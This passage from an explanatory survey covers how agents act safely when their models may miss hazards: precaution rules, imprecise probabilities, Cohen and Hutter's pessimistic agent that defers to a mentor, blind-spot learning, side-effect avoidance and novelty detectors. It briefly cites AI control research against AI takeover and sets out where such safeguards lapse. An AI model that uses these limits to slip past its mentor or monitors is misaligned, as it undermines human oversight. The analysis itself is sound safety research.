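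Each discovery confirms that the agent's earlier view was incomplete, but no experience can confirm that a view was complete, since something might still be missing. Grant and Quiggin partly allow for this by letting the agent judge from experience that some actions are well understood, so that only the others call for special caution.

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, turn this reasoning into two rules. Both require a secure option, which cannot lead to surprises. The strong rule excludes any plan that experience suggests may lead to a surprise worse than the secure option. The modified rule permits such a plan if the agent can add a fallback that limits the loss.

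Their main example is a manager who must decide whether to approve a project. The project brings a benefit of 10, and she knows of a 20 per cent chance that it will cause damage of 20, so she expects a net gain of 10 − 4 = 6. Unknown to her, half of all such projects have a hazard that would raise the damage to 100, which gives those projects an expected value of −10. A study costing 1 would reveal whether hers is one of them.

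| Rule | Plan | Value by the manager's model | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | Approve without a study | 6 | −2 |
| Strong precaution | Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |
| Modified precaution | Study, then approve unless there is a hidden hazard | 5 | 2 |

The study is a waste of money according to the manager's own model, because she cannot think of anything it might find. Her reason for paying for it has to come from her experience of earlier projects, which is outside the model. Strong precaution rules out even the study, since she may pay for it and then have to reject the project. If only 30 per cent of projects had the hidden hazard, approving without a study would be worth 1.2 on average, and strong precaution would do worse than ignoring surprises.

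For the robot, the strong rule favours the usual route, provided that route is secure. The modified rule permits the shortcut if, for example, the robot can look down it first, at a loss of 0.02, and turn back if it sees anything strange. This plan is worth 0.68 if nothing strange appears and 0.58 if the robot has to turn back. The possible gain of 0.08 and loss of 0.02 meet Grant and Quiggin's condition that the gain without a surprise should exceed the loss with one. A plan that meets this condition is worthwhile whenever a surprise is no more likely than not, so the robot needs only a rough estimate of how likely a surprise is.

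The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in 2003 that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, because every course has some risk. Grant and Quiggin's rules avoid this problem by applying only when there is a secure option, meaning one free of surprises. They give no guidance to a patient who has no such option, as may happen when choosing between taking a new medicine and leaving an illness untreated.

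### Can unawareness make options incomparable?

So far each theory has recommended one of the two routes. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that some choices have no answer, because the agent has no good reason to choose any particular probability or value for the possibilities it is missing. It should consider every assignment of probabilities and values that fits its evidence and calculate the options' expected values under each one. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every assignment. If each option has the higher expected value under some assignments, the two are incomparable. DiGiovanni rejects averaging over the assignments, because the weights would be just as arbitrary.

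Suppose the robot can only estimate that the chance of a surprise on the shortcut is between 0.05 and 0.35, and that a surprise is worth between −2 and 1. If the chance is 0.35, the shortcut is worth about 0.8 when a surprise is worth 1, and about −0.25 when a surprise is worth −2. The usual route is worth 0.6, which lies between these figures, so neither route is better in both cases.

DiGiovanni applies this conclusion to impartial altruism, which tries to take into account every effect of an action on everyone, however distant. He accepts that in everyday, local decisions like the robot's, our estimates are usually precise enough to identify the better option. In impartial altruism, he argues, we discover new considerations in a biased way. For example, people who want to act may think mainly of reasons to act, and what they read and whom they talk to affect what occurs to them. This bias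 also undermines species sampling, because Schipper's rules assume that the agent draws each new item in the same way as the last.

DiGiovanni also argues that even the possibilities we can name are too vague to evaluate. His example is research on AI control, which develops ways to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they have the wrong goals. He supposes that such research might lower the probability that AI systems take over and impose their values by as much as 2 percentage points, or raise it by as much as 1. He admits that he made these numbers up, and challenges anyone who prefers a narrower range to justify it.

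Other writers dispute the width of such ranges. DiGiovanni quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who doubt that any plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for work on the long-term future. *The Train to Arbitraryland* uses simplified hypothetical choices to argue that the most radical readings of DiGiovanni's thesis are implausible. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, discusses a proposal by Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé. In one version, an altruist sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better and compares the options by their effects on everyone else.

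Any two options become incomparable if the agent allows a wide enough range of estimates, so DiGiovanni's argument depends on whether the evidence permits such a range. His point about biased discovery is a good reason to doubt a precise estimate, but a weaker reason to think that the possible harms and benefits are large enough to reverse every comparison.

### Where the theories disagree

The table gives each theory's recommendation for three versions of the shortcut. The u*(x) column uses a 10 per cent chance of a surprise, and the last column uses DiGiovanni's test, even though he did not intend it for small choices.

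| Shortcut | Value for the unknown, u*(x) | Modified precaution | Better under every estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surprise may be very costly | Shortcut if u*(x) is above −0.3 | Usual route | Neither route |
| No trip can be worth less than 0 | Shortcut | Usual route | Shortcut, if no estimate puts a surprise above 14% |
| The robot can look first and turn back | Look first, unless u*(x) is above 0.4 | Look first | Looking first beats the usual route, if no estimate puts a surprise above 80% |

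If an agent compares expected values, a limit on losses can be enough for it to choose, even when its estimates are imprecise. Modified precaution still excludes the shortcut in the second row, because a surprise could leave the robot with less than the 0.6 it can count on.

The theories differ least when the robot can look first. Looking is worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities, and the robot doesn't need to know how bad the surprise would be. An agent that values the unknown highly enough would still go straight in, and DiGiovanni's test cannot rank going straight in against looking first. The calculation assumes that the robot recognises every surprise in time to turn back, including dangers of a kind it has never met. If it can miss one, its choice again depends on the value of the unknown.

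## Can an agent act safely when its model may be missing something?

An agent can be guaranteed to learn to act nearly optimally and still cause a disaster while learning. URMAX's optimism leads it to explore what it knows least about, and its guarantee concerns long-run average reward, which a single disaster hardly changes. A loss of 100 lowers the average over a million steps by only 0.0001. Cohen and Hutter, whose pessimistic agent was mentioned earlier, cite another of their results from 2020, which shows that an agent guaranteed to eventually act optimally in very general environments cannot behave safely.

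### A number the model cannot supply

Suppose a familiar action always pays 1. A new action pays 1.5, except that with probability p a hazard strikes and the agent loses 100 instead. The new action is better on average only if

1.5(1 − p) − 100p > 1

which means that p must be below about 0.49 per cent. An agent whose model has no hazard compares 1.5 with 1 and takes the new action. Its calculation is correct for its model, and nothing in the model indicates that the choice depends on p.

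The agent could try to learn p by experience, but each trial carries the same risk as the action itself. To rule out a p of 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, it needs 598 trials in a row without an accident. If p is 0.5 per cent, the agent has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the hazard during those trials. A shorter test is safer but gives weaker evidence. Even if p is 2 per cent, four times the acceptable level, the agent has a 13 per cent chance of getting through 100 trials unharmed.

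### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with a list of world models and a weight for each, which it updates by Bayes' rule. These models are more general than MDPs, since what happens next may depend on the whole history. At each step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined weight exceeds a chosen level β. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case performance across the selected models.

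Suppose the agent has two models of the new action. In the first, the action always gives a reward of 1.5, and in the second, it always gives −100. If the second model has a weight of 0.003 and β is 0.999, the agent has to consider both models, because the first has a weight of only 0.997. The worst case for the new action is then −100, so the agent stays with the familiar one. An agent that maximised expected reward would take the new action, because its expected reward is about 1.2.

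With a lower β, the same rule can make the agent reckless, because pessimism protects it only against models probable enough to be considered. If the second model has a weight of 3 per cent and β is 0.95, the agent considers only the first model and takes the new action. The expected reward across both models is about −1.5, so an ordinary agent would refuse.

A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also does this if its worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible value.

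Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers falls towards zero. It can also do better. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, and the agent learns to take the first more than half the time.

Their safety theorem covers any event E that a program could recognise from the agent's history and next action, within limits on time and memory. The designers don't have to describe E or know that it is dangerous. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor having chosen the action, is at most

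(1 − β) / w

Here w is the initial weight of the true model's "disaster version", which makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

The proof works because no observation can favour the true model over its disaster version before E happens. So if β is high enough, the agent includes the disaster version among the models it considers. Under this version, any action that causes E is worth nothing, so the agent either takes another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor. The bound is above zero because misleading observations can reduce the true model's weight, and its disaster version's weight with it. But the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value, for example, is at most one in a hundred.

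The theorem may require a β very close to 1. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep the risk at 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. The benefit is limited because the disaster version's weight stays at a fixed fraction of the true model's until E happens. If that fraction is one in a million, no amount of demonstration will allow a lower β.

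### If the true model is not on the list

Both results assume that the true model is on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter suggest a list of essentially every model that a computer program could express, which is broad enough that the assumption does little harm. But no real computer could run an agent with such a list, and they leave practical approximations to others.

A practical agent needs a much shorter list of models. If none of them includes the hazard, the new action is worth 1.5 under every model. The worst case is then also 1.5, and the agent takes the action whatever the value of β.

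Some of the protection can remain even if the true model is not on the list, although Cohen and Hutter do not make this argument. Suppose a designer gives every model on the list its own disaster version for E, with 1 per cent of that model's weight. Until E happens, the disaster versions together hold about 1 per cent of the total weight, however the weight shifts among the models. With β at 0.995, the agent has to consider at least one of them. It will therefore not cause E by itself, even if every model on the list is wrong. E could be as general as the first use of a particular action, so the designer would not need to know what the hazard was. The agent would lose its guarantee of doing as well as the mentor, since that depends on the true model being on the list.

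This argument and the theorem both require that the agent can tell from its own record whether E has happened. If the mentor has once left the umbrella behind in dry weather, a Coffee-Robot without a rain variable has a precedent for doing so, and the theorem no longer rules out the robot doing the same in a storm.

### Learning where the model is blind

An agent that cannot represent a hazard may still learn which situations call for care. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents trained in a simulator that lacks some feature of the real world. One of their examples is a self-driving car whose simulator has no emergency vehicles. The car cannot tell a road with an ambulance from one without, so it drives on when it should pull over.

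A state in the agent's model is a blind spot if the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look like it. An expert who sees the real state gives a limited amount of feedback, from which the agent learns to predict its blind spots. The agent then acts as before but asks what to do wherever it predicts one. It doesn't learn which variable its model is missing, unlike Innes and Lascarides' agent, which asks its expert for that variable.

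A single correction proves that a state is a blind spot, but a state may still be unsafe after any number of approvals. If a hazard is present on one visit in 200, the agent has a 61 per cent chance of receiving 100 approvals in a row. Demonstrations can make a safe state look like a blind spot, because the expert may choose a different action when the agent's choice would also have been fine. Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimated how reliable the labels were, then trained a classifier to predict blind spots in states that nobody had labelled.

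They tested the method on two simple games. In one, a bird has to fly between pipes, and flying high near a copper pipe costs 100. The agent cannot see what a pipe is made of. The table gives the results with a lenient expert, who objects only to the more serious mistakes:

| Agent | Reward | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.66 | 100% |
| Learned from corrections | −125.44 | 14% |
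| Learned from demonstrations | −186.46 | 23% |
| Learned from demonstrations, with its own choices reviewed | −373.46 | 5% |
| Never asks | −316.17 | 0% |

With corrections, the agent recovered 58 per cent of the difference in reward between never asking and always asking, while asking on only one step in seven. But its reward remained far below zero, so it still made serious mistakes.

The agent with reviewed demonstrations did worse than one that never asked. The expert flew low from the start, so the agent never saw the dangerous region. Flying high was not yet a serious mistake in the early states, so the expert marked them as safe during the review. The agent then flew high without asking and reached places it had no feedback about.

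The method assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent can see. An ambulance, for example, may be unusually large or have an unusual colour. Without such a clue, the agent can only ask for help every time. In the coin-toss problem, a correct map of blind spots would mark the only visible state as a blind spot, so the agent would earn 1 in every round but never act without help.

Later work used an agent's behaviour to infer its blind spots. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) describes a simulated agent that confuses red with green, and reports that an observer could work out this blind spot from the agent's demonstrations. When the agent's behaviour was very noisy, however, an observer that did not allow for noise also inferred blind spots that did not exist.

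### Harm outside the task

An agent may also do harm because its model covers only what matters for its task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) surveys this problem. In one of its cases, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it.

One approach is to forbid any change that the user has not permitted. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) sort the features of a factored MDP into those that the agent may change, those that it must not change and those it is unsure about. The agent treats the features it is unsure about as forbidden and looks for the best policy that does not change them. It may then ask the user one question, about a limited number of features, to see whether a better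 policy is allowed.

Suppose a robot has three routes. The shortest crosses a carpet and is worth 10, another requires moving a box and is worth 8, and a third disturbs nothing and is worth 4. The robot can ask whether it is allowed to dirty the carpet or whether it is allowed to move the box, but not both. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the answer is no but it could have moved the box, so it gets 4 instead of 8. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the answer is no but it could have crossed the carpet, so it gets 4 instead of 10. The robot asks about the carpet because its greatest possible regret, the value it misses out on, is then 4 rather than 6.

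Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. It always found the best question by this standard, and needed less computation than a method that checked every possible question. The grid always contained one route without carpets, so the robot always had a safe policy. Their follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), covers the case where the agent knows of no safe policy. The agent asks about as few features as possible until it finds one or proves that none exists. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the agent stops working if there is no safe policy.

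Zhang and colleagues' agent knows the complete MDP and is unsure only of what the user permits. If its model has no feature for the carpet, it will cross the carpet without asking. But leaving features alone until the user permits a change can still prevent harm missing from the agent's model. Zhang and colleagues mention a cat that gets out when a robot leaves a door open. A robot that has a feature for the door but none for the cat will keep the door shut until the user allows it to open it. If the robot asks for permission, the cat's safety depends on whether the user thinks of the cat.

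*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes an agent that learns a penalty for side effects from feedback. The agent first calculates the best reward it can earn for its task, then looks for the policy with the fewest side effects among those that give up at most a set amount of this reward, called the slack. If pushing a box across a rug takes 10 steps and going round takes 13, the agent needs a slack of at least 3 to avoid the rug.

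In simulated box-pushing and driving problems, the agent needed the least feedback when a person corrected it as it worked. When it asked about actions at random and the person disapproved of every side effect, it needed about 500 answers to reduce side effects substantially. Demonstrations did not always help, because the agent learned nothing about states that the demonstrator never visited.

This method puts the task ahead of side effects, so it suits only harm that the user can tolerate. If the agent in the hazard example has learned the hazard's exact penalty but records it as a side effect, it must still take the new action whenever the slack is below 0.5, because the familiar action gives up 0.5 of the task's reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore exclude harm that threatens safety.

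The survey also describes methods that penalise an agent for moving the world away from a baseline, or for reducing its own ability to do other things later. These methods don't need a list of bad outcomes, but the agent's features must represent the change. A robot with no feature for the state of the rug would measure no difference between a clean rug and a dirty one. The 2022 paper proposes that a person rearrange the surroundings instead, for instance by rolling up the rug. This doesn't require changing the robot's model, but the person has to foresee the damage.

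### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

An agent can watch for anything unlike its past experience, and then stop or ask for help, rather than learn about particular harms. Some detectors compare what happens with what the agent's model predicts. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), for example, the agent treats two violations in a row of the same learned rule as a sign that the world has changed. The researchers chose two to balance false alarms against missed changes. Such an agent can adapt to a lasting change, but it gets no warning of a one-time hazard, because the accident is the first violation.

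Recent tests show how far detectors must trade missed dangers against false alarms. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares detectors for reinforcement learning agents, each set to catch 95 per cent of abnormal steps. The best one also raised an alarm on 12.8 per cent of normal steps, and another, PEDM, on 22.0 per cent. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, concludes that designers must choose whether to prioritise overall accuracy, few false alarms or a quick response.

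Detection rates also vary widely between kinds of novelty. *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (2026) reports a test on seven kinds of fault that the researchers had hidden from the system. The system recognised 548 of 611 examples (89.7 per cent) as new. It caught every case of one valve fault but only 6 of 11 cases of a blockage in a service line. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) describes a defence for groups of AI agents that work together. The defence detected an average of 61.8 per cent of attacks of four new kinds, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8 per cent at the end of the test.

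Rates like these can be useful even when far from perfect. Suppose the agent in the hazard example checks for novelty before each use of the new action, and takes the familiar action if it gets an alarm. The table shows how likely the hazard can be before the new action stops being worthwhile. The rates in the middle two rows come from tests on other problems, so they only illustrate the calculation.

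| Detector | Hazards caught | False alarms | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.49% |
| With OpenEvoShield's rates | 61.8% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| With the best reinforcement learning detector's rates | 95% | 12.8% | 7.9% |
| Cannot sense this hazard | 12.8% | 12.8% | 0.49% |

With a good detector, the new action is acceptable at a hazard rate about 16 times as high, despite the false alarms. The agent still needs to estimate p, but the estimate can be much rougher.

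In the last row, the hazard leaves no sign that the detector can pick up, so alarms are as common in safe conditions as in dangerous ones, and the acceptable p is the same as without a detector. This can happen even when the agent's sensors register the difference. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) explains that many detectors measure novelty indirectly, through substitutes such as a neural network's uncertainty about its answer. One image-recognition network classifies pictures of striped textures with high confidence, although it never learned to recognise them, so a detector that relies on the network's uncertainty can miss them.

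False alarms matter more when dangers are rare. If one step in 1,000 is dangerous, a detector that catches 95 per cent of dangers and raises an alarm on 12.8 per cent of normal steps produces about 135 false alarms for every true one. A person who must answer them all may stop paying attention. Stopping must also be safe, which it is for a robot in an office but not for a car on a motorway.

### When nobody knows about the hazard

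From corrections and answers to its questions about side effects, an agent can learn only what someone else already knows. If the expert doesn't know that the new action can lead to a loss of 100, she will not correct the agent for taking it. Her approval may even make matters worse, because the agent will treat it as evidence that the action is safe. An agent that learns a penalty from feedback has the same problem. It could also learn the penalty by trying the action, but it would suffer the harm in doing so.

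A novelty detector can warn of a hazard nobody has thought of if the hazard looks unusual before it causes harm. Pessimism and the rule against changing unfamiliar features need no such warning because they restrict an action just because it lacks precedent or permission. They give the broadest protection of the methods discussed here, but they do not distinguish dangerous novelties from harmless ones.

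Their protection can also end before anyone discovers the hazard. Suppose the hazard strikes on 1 per cent of uses, and the mentor, who has never heard of it, takes the new action ten times. There is a 90 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong, in which case the agent has a precedent and the theorem no longer rules out the action, even though it is worth only about 0.49 on average. If something goes wrong, the mentor suffers the accident in the agent's place. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee against catastrophe therefore depends on a mentor who can be trusted not to cause one, either because the mentor knows about the hazard or because the mentor's habits happen to avoid it.

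### The cost of caution

If the new action is harmless, an agent that never takes it gives up a third of the reward it could have had. Over 10,000 steps, it loses 5,000 in reward, about as much as it would lose from 49 accidents. It also never learns whether the action is harmless or deadly, since its record is the same either way.

How much caution is worthwhile depends on whether one trial can show if the new action is safe. In the original example, the hazard strikes at random, so one safe trial is little evidence that the next will be safe. Suppose instead that the new action is either always harmless or always causes a loss of 100, as with a mushroom that is either edible or poisonous. The agent has 10,000 steps left and can return to the familiar action after a bad result. Compared with the familiar action, a single trial risks a loss of 101 for the chance to gain 5,000. The trial is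 worthwhile unless the agent thinks the new action is more than 98 per cent likely to be harmful.

If a bad result also ends all further reward, the agent should try the action only if it thinks the chance of harm is below about 33 per cent, which is still far above the 0.49 per cent threshold for the random hazard. A rule against all unprecedented actions treats these cases alike and would forbid many trials that are well worth the risk.

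According to Cohen and Hutter, Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in practice. Cohen and Hutter's own agent avoids some of this harm because the mentor can set new precedents for it. But as β approaches one, it becomes almost certain that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take. It may combine the mentor's actions better than the mentor does, but it will not discover any that the mentor would never try.

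Asking also takes up the expert's time. The bird that learned from corrections asked on 14 per cent of steps and still lost heavily. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that a designer can lower the threshold at which the agent asks, which would prevent more mistakes but require more of the expert's time. In the hazard example, suppose each question reduces the reward by 0.1 and the expert always recognises the hazard. An agent that asks before every use of the new action then earns about 1.4 per step when the hazard is rare. This is more than the 1 it would earn from the familiar action, but it requires an expert who is available and knows what to look for.
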